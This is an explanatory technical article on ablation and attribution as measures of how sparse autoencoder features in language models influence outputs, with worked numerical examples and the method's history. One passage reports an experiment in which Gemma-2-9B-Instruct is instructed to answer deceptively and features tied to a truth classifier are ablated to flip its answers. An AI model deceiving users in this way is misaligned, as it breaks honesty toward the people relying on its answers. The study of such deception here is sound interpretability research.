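# Ablation and attribution as measures of a feature's influence on a model's output

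## What is a feature, and what does it mean for one to influence the output?

Ablation and attribution measure how much one internal part of a neural network contributes to the network's output. Ablation removes the part and reruns the network, while attribution uses calculus to estimate what the removal would do. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps a person can follow. In work on large language models, the part is now often a feature, which is a direction in the model's internal activity that a small auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder, has learned from data. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a famous bridge, a bug in a program or a mood.

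### From the residual stream to features

Most language models are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a score for every token that could come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the inside of such a model in terms that later work on features still uses. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The running total, called the residual stream, is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a matrix converts the total into the scores for the next token, called logits. Attention layers carry information from token to token,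 so the contents of the stream at an early word can alter the prediction at the end of the sentence.

Since every layer adds to the residual stream, we can ask what the model would have done without one of the added vectors. Choosing the vectors is hard. Single coordinates of the stream are poor candidates, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that act on it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Neurons inside the layers are better defined, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept its own combination of neurons.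 If that is right, the natural units are directions, and there are more of them than the space has dimensions.

Researchers look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which works in two steps. The encoder multiplies the model's activity x at a token by a learned matrix, adds a bias and sets every negative result to zero. This yields one number per feature, the activation fᵢ, which says how strongly feature i is present at that token. The decoder then multiplies each activation by that feature's decoder vector dᵢ, sums the results and adds a fixed bias b. The sum never matches x exactly, so a remainder e, the error term, completes the equation:

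x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + e

Training penalises the SAE for large errors and large activations. The penalty on activations drives most of them to zero, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the main example of the method at scale, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activity. The error term therefore contained up to 35 per cent of the variance, and its effect on the output cannot be attributed to any feature. The penalty on activations is also known to cause shrinkage, in which the SAE systematically underestimates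 nonzero activations.

Only the product of a feature's activation f and its decoder vector d enters the equation, so doubling f and halving d changes nothing. Bricken and colleagues remove this ambiguity by giving every decoder vector length one, while Templeton and colleagues multiply the vector's length into the activation they report. The choice of convention affects comparisons of two features' activations, but not measures built on the product fd. Features also depend on the SAE that produced them. A single "San Francisco" feature in the 1-million-feature SAE corresponds to two features in the 4-million one and to eleven narrower ones in the largest, so the influence of "the San Francisco feature" is undefined until one specifies the SAE.

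The SAE's training loss also has no term for the model's output. As Bricken and colleagues point out, their method does not use the downstream effects of the decoder vectors. An SAE finds directions that describe the model's activity using only a few at a time. Whether later layers use a given direction has to be tested separately.

### One number to explain

A model's output at a token is a score for every entry in its vocabulary. Before anyone can call a feature's effect on that output large or small, they have to reduce the scores to a single number. The usual choice is a logit difference, the score for one next token minus the score for another. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the unfinished text: John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels. The number they set out to explain was

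L = logit("sad") − logit("happy")

Because L is the logit of "sad" minus the logit of "happy", it equals the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. A model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary, and that sum cancels when one probability is divided by another. The two words are equally likely when L = 0, and "sad" is about seven times as likely as "happy" when L = 2.

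The subtraction also removes effects that the two words share. For example, a feature that marks only that an emotion word comes next would raise the logits of "sad" and "happy" equally. It would not change the difference between them, although it would look important if we measured only the logit of "sad". *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends the logit difference for this reason.

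Probability, the obvious alternative, has a further weakness. When it is near zero, it can't fall much further, so it can miss a part of the model that works against the answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, observed this in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences where John gives something to Mary and the model has to supply "Mary". Earlier work had found two attention heads (units within an attention layer) that lower the score of the correct name. Zhang and Nanda used activation patching, which replaces an internal value with its value from another prompt and reruns the model. When the second prompt differed by a swapped name, logit difference detected both heads but probability detected only one. When they corrupted the prompt with random noise instead, both metrics detected both heads, so the weakness does not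 appear in every set-up.

A researcher who uses a logit difference has to choose a particular contrast. Subtracting the "happy" logit from the "sad" logit helps explain why the model favours one mood over its opposite. If the researcher subtracted the "angry" logit instead, different features might rank highest. Templeton and colleagues also allow the average logit over all tokens as the baseline, which comes closer to explaining why the model favours "sad" at all.

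Once the output is a single number, calculus applies to it. An ordinary run of the model, from the tokens through the layers to the logits, is a forward pass, and it produces L. A backward pass goes through the same layers in reverse order, applies the chain rule at each of them, and produces the gradient of L. For every coordinate of x, the gradient g gives the rate at which L would change if that coordinate rose slightly and the rest of x stayed put. One backward pass supplies these slopes at every token of the prompt. For a small change v in the activity,

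L(x + v) ≈ L(x) + g · v

where the dot product g · v multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. In a space of two dimensions with g = (3, −1), the change v = (0.1, 0.2) would raise L by about 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

The slope reliably predicts only the effect of small changes to x, because attention, normalisation and other operations between the middle of the model and its logits make the relation between x and L nonlinear. Removing a feature altogether may be a large change, so the slope may not predict its effect.

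### Presence, estimated effect, measured effect

A few hundred features are active at each token, so even John's short sentence yields a long list of candidates, and a researcher needs some way to rank them. Three numbers are available for each feature at each token.

The activation f measures how strongly the feature is present. The encoder computes it without using L, so f would be the same whether the researcher had asked about "sad" and "happy" or about "Paris" and "Rome".

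The ablation effect measures how much the output actually changes when the feature is removed. It equals the original L minus the L obtained by setting the feature's activation to zero and rerunning the rest of the model. If L is 2.0 in the normal run and 1.4 without the feature, the ablation effect is 0.6. If L rises to 2.3 instead, the effect is −0.3.

The attribution is how much the output would change if the slope of L stayed constant as the feature's activation fell to zero. It equals the activation times the dot product of the feature's decoder vector with the gradient, and it can be computed without rerunning the model for each feature.

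Attribution and ablation effect use the same sign convention. A positive value means the feature supports the output, here "sad" over "happy", and a negative value means the feature works against it. Activations are never negative, so a very active feature may be the main one working against the output, and its activation would not show this.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example with Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. The researchers had ranked the model's features with a statistical method based on how activations vary with the output across many prompts. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, even though it moved the model's activity four times as far as ablating the 23rd-ranked feature did. Ablating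 the 23rd feature raised the probability to 0.403. Its ablation effect on probability is therefore 0.349 − 0.403 = −0.054, which means the feature had been lowering the probability of "Turkish". (Guo and colleagues subtract in the opposite order and would count this as a positive change.) A gradient from a single backward pass closely predicted both results. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their aggregate results, so it shows how much the measures can differ but not how often they do.

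Most of the evidence on how well two measures agree is a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 when the paired values fall exactly on a rising straight line and near 0 when they have no linear relation. Correlation does not depend on scale, so an estimate that was always half the true effect would still have a correlation of 1 with it. A few very large values can also dominate the result. Rank agreement compares only the order of the features, for instance by counting how many of the top ten on one measure are also in the top ten on the other.

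### Influence and meaning

Ablation and attribution try to measure a feature's influence on one output in one context, which is different from what the feature represents. For example, one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet represents the Golden Gate Bridge and is active on pictures of the bridge and mentions of it in several languages. On a prompt where this feature's activation is zero at every token, ablating it has no effect on the output. When Templeton and colleagues set the feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. This experiment, an example of steering, shows how the feature can affect the output at an extreme activation, but not how much it contributes at its natural activation in an ordinary sentence.

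Templeton and colleagues warn that a feature could in principle respond consistently to something yet have no function in the model. Bricken and colleagues say that in a good set of features, people should be able to interpret both when each feature is active and how changing it affects later layers. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) states that a causal claim about a feature requires intervening on the feature and measuring what changes.

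Even when researchers intervene on a feature, the effect they measure depends on the token positions and prompts they choose. Templeton and colleagues zero a feature at one token position, so a feature active at both "alone" and "feels" has two ablation effects. Guo and colleagues zero it at every position but the first and obtain a single effect. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) treat zero ablation as a kind of patching, and caution that patching results don't show how a model behaves on prompts the researcher hasn't tested. For example, a sadness feature that pushes the model towards "sad" in the sentence about John may not do so in another sentence.

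## How does ablation measure a feature's effect?

Researchers usually ablate an SAE feature by setting its activation to zero (zero ablation), but they can also replace it with the feature's average activation or its activation on another prompt. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) defends zero as a principled choice for sparse features, though not for neurons.

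### Subtracting one feature

Suppose we want to know how much a sadness feature at the word "alone" in the sentence about John contributes to L, the logit of "sad" minus the logit of "happy".

1. Run the model on the prompt and record L. Save the activity x at "alone" in the layer that the SAE describes.
2. Pass x through the SAE's encoder to get the feature's activation fᵢ.
3. Subtract the feature's contribution, fᵢdᵢ, from x.
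4. Put the result back in place of x, run the remaining layers and record the new L.
5. Subtract the new L from the old one.

If L(x) stands for the output as a function of the activity at that token, with the activity at the other tokens held fixed in that layer, then

ablation effect = L(x) − L(x − fᵢdᵢ)

Some papers describe the third step differently. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* encodes the activity, sets the chosen activations to zero, decodes what remains and adds back the original error term. The result is the same vector. For example, take an SAE with two active features in a space of two dimensions:

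x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + e = (0, 1) + (2, 0) + (1.8, 2.4) + (0.2, −0.4) = (4, 3)

Subtracting the second feature's contribution from x gives (4, 3) − (1.8, 2.4) = (2.2, 0.6). Decoding without that feature gives (0, 1) + (2, 0) = (2, 1), and adding the error term gives the same result, (2.2, 0.6).

The sign of the effect is a convention. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, subtract the normal output from the ablated one, so a feature that increases the output gets a negative number.

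### What the later layers recompute

Templeton and colleagues describe the result as the "full, potentially nonlinear causal effect" of the feature's activation at that position. It is full because every layer after the subtraction runs again on the altered activity. Those layers contain three kinds of nonlinear operation, each of which can make the effect larger or smaller than one would expect from the feature's own contribution.

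Normalisation can give a feature an indirect effect on the output, because it rescales the activity before it enters a layer. In a simplified version, the model divides the vector by its length, and the output L is ten times the first coordinate of the result. If x = (3, 4), its length is 5 and L = 10 × 3/5 = 6. Ablating a feature that contributes (0, 4) leaves the vector (3, 0), whose length is 3, so L rises to 10. The ablation effect is 6 − 10 = −4, although the feature added nothing to the first coordinate. The feature had lowered L by making the vector longer, which made the first coordinate smaller after the division.

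Activation functions in later layers can greatly reduce the change caused by ablating a feature. Suppose a neuron outputs only the part of its input above 0.8, and receives 0.5 from our feature and 0.4 from another. Its total input is 0.9, so it outputs 0.1. Without our feature, its input is 0.4 and it outputs 0, so removing an input of 0.5 changes the neuron's output by only 0.1.

Attention can also change which tokens the model draws on. An attention head at "feels" compares that token with each earlier one, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and copies in information according to those weights. If the sadness feature helps make "alone" a good match, removing it lowers the weight on "alone" and raises the weights on other words. Ablation captures both changes, as well as any compensation by later layers for the missing feature.

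Removing a feature at "alone" can't affect the activity at earlier words, because the model processes text from left to right. The layers before the subtraction also keep their original values. The other features in the same SAE keep their contributions too, because the researcher subtracts one vector and doesn't run the encoder again.

### One position or all of them

Ablating a feature one token at a time shows where in the prompt it matters. Bricken and colleagues instead subtract the feature at every token of the text, using its activation at that token.

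Many experiments ablate only at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. This can miss a feature completely. If a feature is active only at "alone", ablating it at the last token, "feels", subtracts zero. But attention may already have carried the feature's influence to "feels", where it is now part of other features or of the error term.

The effects of ablating a feature at single positions don't necessarily add up to the effect of ablating it everywhere. Suppose a feature supplies 0.5 from each of two tokens to the earlier neuron with a threshold of 0.8, so the neuron outputs 0.2. Ablating the feature at either token alone brings the output to zero, an effect of 0.2, so the two effects sum to 0.4. Ablating it at both tokens also brings the output to zero, so the joint effect is only 0.2. When their prompts have no common template, Marks and colleagues sum a feature's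 estimated effects across positions before averaging over prompts. This sum is useful for ranking features, but it can differ from the effect of a joint ablation.

### Keeping the error term

The subtraction leaves the error term e in the activity. A researcher could instead discard e and run the later layers on the SAE's reconstruction alone, but the model performs worse on a reconstruction even when every feature is present. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) replaced the residual stream in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model, with its reconstruction, and the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among, so a higher value means worse predictions. Larger SAEs have the same problem. *Scaling and evaluating sparse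 autoencoders* (2024) substituted the output of a 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4, which made GPT-4's predictions about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

Discarding e can therefore distort a feature's measured effect. Suppose L is 2.0 in the normal run, 1.2 on the reconstruction, and 0.9 on the reconstruction without the feature. Comparing the normal run with the reconstruction without the feature gives an effect of 1.1, but 0.8 of that comes from discarding e and would appear in the result for every feature. Comparing the two reconstructions gives 0.3, which is a fair measure of the feature's effect when e is missing, but the effect might be 0.6 when e is kept.

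For this reason, researchers usually keep the error term. Adding it back ensures that inserting the SAE doesn't change the model's output, as *A is for Absorption* (2024) explains. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this when it splices SAEs into the model. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) removes selected features directly from the original residual stream, which preserves whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues also estimate the effects of the error terms alongside those of the features. In their SAEs for Pythia-70M, the errors made up only 1 to 15 per cent of the variance, but they report that removing the residual-stream errors "severely disrupts the model".

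Keeping e also has a drawback, because part of the concept may remain in it. This is likely in SAEs trained with a penalty on activations, because the penalty causes shrinkage, making activations too small. If a feature's activation should be 5 and the encoder reports 4, subtracting 4d leaves one unit of d in the stream. Ablation then measures the effect of removing what the SAE found, which may be smaller than the effect of removing the concept. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found no shrinkage in TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations at each token and need no penalty.

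### Choosing the output

The same ablation can have a large effect on one measure of the output and none on another. For example, a model with a three-word vocabulary might assign logits of 2 to "sad", 0 to "happy" and 1 to "tired". If ablating a feature raises the logit of "tired" to 3 and leaves the other two unchanged, the logit difference between "sad" and "happy" stays at 2, so the measured effect is zero. But the probability of "sad" falls from 0.67 to 0.26, and its log-probability falls by 0.94. By these two measures, the feature supported "sad" by keeping the logit of "tired" low.

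A logit difference compares two particular words, while log-probability measures one word against all the others. Guo and colleagues use the log-probability of the answer. Marks and colleagues use the difference in log-probability between two words, such as "are" and "is" after "The teacher", which equals the logit difference.

Loss is the negative log-probability of the token that comes next in a text, usually averaged over many tokens. The change in loss after ablating a feature shows whether the feature helps the model predict real text, without requiring a choice of words to compare. Removing a helpful feature raises the loss, so a positive change means the feature helped. A feature will look harmful on a token if it pushes the model towards a sensible word that the writer didn't use.

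Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the effect of ablation by counting changed answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer "True" or "False" deceptively about factual statements, and subtracted whole sets of features at the last token of the prompt. Ablating 16 features that they had selected as relevant to both the model's answer and a truth classifier flipped 13 per cent of the answers, while ablating random features flipped 1 per cent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablation probably had not simply broken it.

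A flip rate doesn't count changes that leave the answer the same. If ablating a feature lowers the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False" from 3 to 0.5, the feature has a large effect on the logit difference, but the model still answers "True". The flip rate also depends on how the features in a set combine. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, it rose as they added features to the set, peaked near 96 features, and then declined because the lower-ranked features moved the logit difference in the opposite direction and partly cancelled the effect of the others.

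Ablation can also be measured by its effect on every logit. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* ablated features in GPT-2 small one at a time at a single token, and measured the change in every logit at that token and later ones, over 16 tokens in total. It subtracted the median change at each token, because raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities. By its measure of spread, ablating a feature affected the equivalent of 10 to 14 per cent of the logits, compared with 60 per cent for ablating a single coordinate of the residual stream. This measures how specific a feature's effect is, but not whether the feature makes a particular word more likely.

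### The feature ablations of 2023

Two groups published ablations of SAE features within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. The first, Cunningham and colleagues, removed a residual stream feature that was active on apostrophes. The logit for "s", which follows the apostrophe in words like "let's", fell the most.

Their procedure lowered the activity along the feature's direction only until the feature was no longer active. In their SAE, this is the same as subtracting fd, because the encoder and decoder used the same vector d, of length one. Subtracting fd therefore lowers the encoder's reading by f × (d · d) = f, which brings it to zero. Most later SAEs learn a separate encoder vector w for each feature. Subtracting fd then lowers the reading by f × (w · d), and the feature might still be active if we ran the encoder again. In such an SAE, "setting the feature to zero" means removing what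 its decoder adds.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues used ablation to check what their features did in a one-layer transformer. Their SAE described the activity of the layer's 512 MLP neurons rather than the residual stream. They ran a text through the model up to those neurons, subtracted one feature's contribution at every token, ran the rest of the model, and recorded how each token's log-likelihood changed.

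The results were displayed on the text itself, with an orange background on the tokens where the feature was active and coloured underlines on the tokens whose predictions changed. The two often fall on different tokens, because the model's activity at one token determines its prediction of the next. For example, if a feature is active on the second word and helps to predict the third, the background appears on the second and the underline on the third.

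In one example, researchers ablated a feature for Arabic script in a short text where it was active on every token. This made all the Arabic tokens less likely and a full stop more likely. The effects were larger where the feature was more active.

Bricken and colleagues had already estimated the feature's effect from the model's weights, by following its decoder vector through the output matrices to the logits. They worried that this estimate could overstate how much the model used the feature. For example, the effect might be too small to matter at real activations, or the feature might be active only where other features had already made Arabic tokens very unlikely. The ablations confirmed the estimate. But this was an easy case, because a one-layer model has little besides normalisation between the neurons and the logits, so a feature's effect is nearly linear. In the middle of a large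 model, the effect of the subtraction passes through many layers of attention and neurons before it reaches the logits.

### Ablation and steering

Steering changes the activity along the same direction as ablation. Templeton and colleagues steer by fixing a feature's activation at a chosen value c at every token, with the error term unchanged. This turns x into

x + (c − f)d

Zero ablation is the case c = 0. It has no strength to tune, since the feature's activation on that prompt determines how much to subtract. If the feature is inactive, f = 0 and ablation changes nothing. Steering adds cd even then, so it can introduce something that was absent. When Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet code without a bug and set a feature for code errors to a high value, the model invented an error message.

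The result depends on the researcher's choice of c. Templeton and colleagues typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum activation, and found that the strength needed for an interesting result varied by feature. At around 100 times the maximum, the model usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. They suspect that steering needs such high values because it changes only one feature, while in ordinary text several related features are active together.

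The encoder never produces a negative activation, so a negative c pushes the activity past the point where the feature is absent. When Templeton and colleagues set the code-error feature to a large negative value on code that contained a bug, the model predicted the output that the code would have given without the bug. This is evidence that the direction affects how the model handles bugs, but measuring how much the feature contributed to the original prediction would require setting it to zero.

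Ablation is slow, however, because each rerun gives the effect of one feature at one position. A full survey of a prompt takes a rerun for every active feature at every token. Ablating a feature at all positions at once takes one rerun per feature, but it doesn't show where the feature acted. Templeton and colleagues therefore often used attribution first to decide which features to ablate.

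## How does attribution estimate that effect from decoder weights and a gradient?

Ablating a feature moves the model's activity from x to x − fᵢdᵢ, and the later layers then have to run again to produce the new L. Attribution avoids the rerun by estimating the change in L from the gradient of L at x, assuming that the gradient stays the same all the way to x − fᵢdᵢ.

### The formula

A Taylor series expresses the value of a smooth function at a new point using its derivatives at the old one. For the output after an ablation, it gives

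L(x − fᵢdᵢ) = L(x) − fᵢ(dᵢ · ∇L) + ½fᵢ²(dᵢ · Hdᵢ) − …

Here ∇L is the gradient of L in the normal run, which we called g earlier. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as x moves. Subtracting both sides from L(x) turns the left side into the ablation effect:

ablation effect = fᵢ(dᵢ · ∇L) − ½fᵢ²(dᵢ · Hdᵢ) + …

Attribution keeps the first term and drops the rest:

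attribution = fᵢ(dᵢ · ∇L)

The first dropped term contains the square of the activation fᵢ. Doubling fᵢ doubles the attribution but quadruples that term, so, other things being equal, the estimate tends to be worse for strongly active features.

For a numerical example, take the SAE from the previous section, where x = (4, 3) and the second feature contributes (1.8, 2.4). Its decoder vector is (0.6, 0.8) and its activation is 3. If the gradient is (3, −1), then

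d₂ · ∇L = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1

and the attribution is 3 × 1 = 3. Attribution therefore predicts that L will fall by 3 if we ablate the feature.

The dot product dᵢ · ∇L is the rate at which L rises per unit of the feature's activation, fᵢ. This follows from the chain rule, because raising fᵢ by a small amount moves x by that amount along dᵢ. The rate holds the other features and the error term fixed, as ablation does.

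A feature's attribution is nonzero only if its activation and slope are both nonzero. If its decoder vector is perpendicular to the gradient, the slope is zero, so the attribution is zero however active the feature is.

### One backward pass for every feature

The gradient is the same whichever feature we ask about, so a researcher can compute it once and reuse it:

1. Run the model on the prompt, record L and save the activity x at every token.
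2. Pass each x through the SAE's encoder to get the activations.
3. Run one backward pass from L to the layer that the SAE describes. This gives a gradient at every token.
4. Multiply each gradient by the decoder matrix, whose columns are the decoder vectors. This gives one slope per feature.
5. Multiply each slope by the feature's activation at that token.

If the residual stream has D dimensions and the SAE has F features, the fourth step multiplies a row of D numbers by a D × F matrix to produce F slopes. F can be in the tens of millions, but inactive features have an attribution of zero, so the researcher needs only the columns for the few hundred features active at the token.

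Each output needs its own gradient, so comparing "sad" with "angry" instead of with "happy" requires another backward pass, though the forward pass and the activations stay the same. Since the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, three backward passes, one for each word, would be enough to compute every contrast between them.

The combined attribution of ten features in the same layer at a token is also the sum of their individual attributions, and summing over tokens gives the attribution for the whole prompt. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* (2023) that attributions for components in different layers can't be added this way, because part of an earlier feature's influence passes through later features and would be counted twice. Even within a layer, the sum treats each feature as if the others were unchanged. If either of two features alone supplies enough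 input to keep a neuron active, the sum misses the effect of removing both, which ablating them together would reveal.

Attribution also requires the output measure to have a nonzero gradient in the normal run. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) note in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that KL divergence, a popular measure, does not. KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their original values. It is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so in the normal run it is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Attribution would therefore give every feature a score of zero, even if ablating some of them changed the probabilities a lot. Syed and colleagues used measures such as the logit difference instead.

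### Four features worked through

A small made-up model shows how the estimate can succeed or fail. Its output depends on the activations of four features, A, B, C and D:

L = 0.5A + 2 × max(0, B − 1) + 3 × min(1, C) + 0 × D

On our prompt, A = 4, B = 2, C = 3 and D = 10, so L = 2 + 2 + 3 + 0 = 7. To keep the vectors simple, suppose each feature has its own coordinate in the model's activity. Then x = (4, 2, 3, 10), and each decoder vector has a 1 in its feature's coordinate and zeros elsewhere.

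One backward pass gives the gradient. L rises by 0.5 for each unit of A. B is above its threshold of 1, so L rises by 2 for each unit of B. C is above its ceiling of 1, so a small change in C doesn't change L, and D never affects L. The gradient is therefore (0.5, 2, 0, 0), and multiplying each slope by the matching activation gives all four attributions, whereas ablation requires four reruns.

| Feature | Activation | Slope | Attribution | L after ablation | Ablation effect |
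|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The estimate for A is exact because the slope of the output with respect to A stays at 0.5 as A goes from 4 to 0.

For B, attribution gives twice the true effect. As B falls from 2 to 1, L falls by 2, as the slope predicts. Lowering B from 1 to zero doesn't change L, but attribution doesn't account for this threshold and predicts a further drop of 2.

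C is a false negative. Lowering C from 3 to 1 leaves L unchanged, but lowering it from 1 to zero reduces L by 3. The slope at C = 3 is zero, so C gets an attribution of zero even though it has the largest ablation effect. The slope is correct for small changes, such as lowering C from 3 to 2.9, but the estimate is wrong because it extends that slope down to C = 0.

D has by far the highest activation but no influence. Attribution and ablation are both zero for D, but ranking by activation would put it first. Attribution alone can't distinguish C from D, because both have a slope of zero at their current activations.

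Adding more terms of the Taylor series wouldn't improve the estimate for B or C. Each function consists of straight pieces, so its second and higher derivatives are all zero at the current activation, and its slope changes at a different activation. A better estimate requires slopes from other points between the current activation and zero, which a method called integrated gradients uses.

Each feature in the example acts on L separately, so there are no interactions, and the example's bends are sharper than most in a real network. But errors like the one for C do occur in language models. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports two kinds of failure in attribution patching that cause significant false negatives.

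### From trimming networks to attribution patching

The formula is older than language models. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky wanted to know which units they could remove from a small neural network without harming its performance. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this exactly takes a full pass through the training data for every unit, so they looked for an approximation.

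They solved this by introducing a coefficient α that scales each unit's output. At α = 1 the unit works normally, and at α = 0 it has no influence on the rest of the network. A unit's relevance is the error at α = 0 minus the error at α = 1, and they estimated it as minus the derivative of the error with respect to α at α = 1. A procedure much like ordinary training computes this derivative for all the units together, with every α left at 1.

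For an SAE feature, the dial α changes fᵢdᵢ to αfᵢdᵢ. The derivative of L with respect to α is then fᵢ(dᵢ · ∇L), which is the attribution. If L is minus the error, Mozer and Smolensky's relevance is the ablation effect and their approximation is the attribution.

They compared the estimated relevance with the true relevance on a network with four inputs. The first input was enough to predict the output perfectly, the second and third were partly correlated with it, and the fourth was uncorrelated. The true relevance of the first input was 5.36, and the others had almost none. The estimates were 0.46 for the first input and between −0.03 and 0.01 for the rest. The approximation therefore identified the right input but gave it less than a tenth of its true relevance. The connection weights were a worse measure of relevance. The second input's weight was 1.23, more than a third of the first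 input's 3.15, although its true relevance was almost zero.

Mozer and Smolensky warned that a unit with large outgoing weights may still have little influence, because the weights' effects may cancel or the receiving units may already be near the limit of their range. The same caution applies to decoder vectors, which is why attribution multiplies them by a gradient from the actual prompt. But the gradient is small when a receiving unit is near its limit, so it can underestimate the effect of removing the input entirely.

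Mozer and Smolensky also ran into the problem that Syed and colleagues later described with KL divergence. Researchers at the time usually trained networks on squared error, whose slope shrinks to zero as the output approaches its target. In one test, one hidden unit had learned a rule that covered 15 of the 16 possible inputs, and another had learned the single exception. With squared error, the estimated relevance was 0.029 for the rule and 0.033 for the exception, which is the wrong order. The network had learned the exception last, so its error on that case was larger and the slope there was steeper. With absolute error, the estimates were 1.49 for the rule and 0.17 for the exception.

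Even rough estimates were useful for deciding what to remove. In another test, a network had to sort toy trains into two groups using seven inputs, though the right two were enough. Mozer and Smolensky repeatedly removed the input with the lowest estimated relevance and retrained the network. This left a sufficient pair in all 100 runs, while random removal would have done so 9.5 per cent of the time.

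Yann LeCun had independently developed a similar procedure for single connections. Later pruning work by LeCun, Denker and Solla, followed by Optimal Brain Surgeon (Hassibi, 1993), also used a Taylor series, expanding the error in terms of the network's weights. Both methods begin with a network at a local minimum of its error, where the first-order term is zero, so they have to use second derivatives to estimate how removing a weight would change the error. Attribution for language models can use the first-order term because it estimates a change in a different quantity. Training minimises the average error over a huge amount of text with respect to the weights, but the logit difference on one prompt can still have a steep slope with respect to the model's activity.

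Nanda brought the first-order estimate to activation patching, which takes a separate forward pass for every value that the researcher copies from one prompt's run into another's. Attribution patching estimates the resulting change in L as

(new value − old value) · gradient

where the gradient comes from the run that would receive the new value. Two forward passes supply the values and one backward pass supplies the gradients, which is enough to estimate every possible patch. Syed and colleagues then applied the same expansion to the connections between a model's parts, and kept the connections with the largest estimated effects.

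For an SAE feature, the old value is its activation fᵢ and the new value is its activation fᵢ′ on the other prompt, so the estimated change is (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)(dᵢ · ∇L). Templeton and colleagues set the new activation to zero, which gives −fᵢ(dᵢ · ∇L). This is the attribution with its sign reversed, because patching subtracts the old output from the new one, while the ablation effect subtracts the new output from the old. Setting the activation to zero requires no second prompt, so one forward and one backward pass are enough.

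Nanda presented the method as a way to generate hypotheses. A researcher might take the parts with the largest estimates and check them by actual patching. In a search like this, false negatives do more harm than false positives. In our example, patching would correct the overestimate for B, but the researcher would never check C.

### Logit weights

The gradient usually depends on the prompt, because attention, neurons and normalisation respond differently to different text. At the very end of the model this dependence almost disappears. All that remains after the last layer is a normalisation step and the unembedding, the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits. Leaving normalisation aside, the logit of a token t is uₜ · x, where uₜ is that token's row of the matrix. For an SAE on the last layer, the gradient of L is simply

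∇L = u_sad − u_happy

and it is the same on every prompt. L is now a straight line in every direction, so attribution equals the ablation effect.

The dot product dᵢ · uₜ is how much one unit of the feature adds to the logit of token t. Calculating it for every token in the vocabulary gives the feature's logit weights, which requires no prompt or backward pass. For example, let d = (0.6, 0.8), u_sad = (2, 1) and u_happy = (1, −1). The feature's logit weight is 2 for "sad" and −0.2 for "happy". At an activation of 3, the feature adds 6 to the "sad" logit and subtracts 0.6 from the "happy" logit, which raises L by 6.6.

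Normalisation makes the result slightly less exact. It divides the feature's contribution to every logit by the same number, which varies with the prompt. This changes the size of the effect but not the order of the tokens. Removing the feature also changes that number, and the logit weights don't include this change.

Bricken and colleagues made estimates of this kind from the weights of their one-layer model. They published such logit effects, along with example texts, for every feature in 90 SAEs. In deeper models, logit weights capture only a feature's direct path to the output. A feature in the middle layers may affect the output mostly by activating other features, and its decoder vector may have little to do with the words it eventually makes more likely. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing* that logit effects typically mean more for features in later layers.

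### Attribution between features

The same formula can measure a feature's influence on another feature. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic use it to draw attribution graphs, which trace how a model gets from a prompt to an output. The nodes are mainly active features, and each edge gives the direct influence of one node on another.

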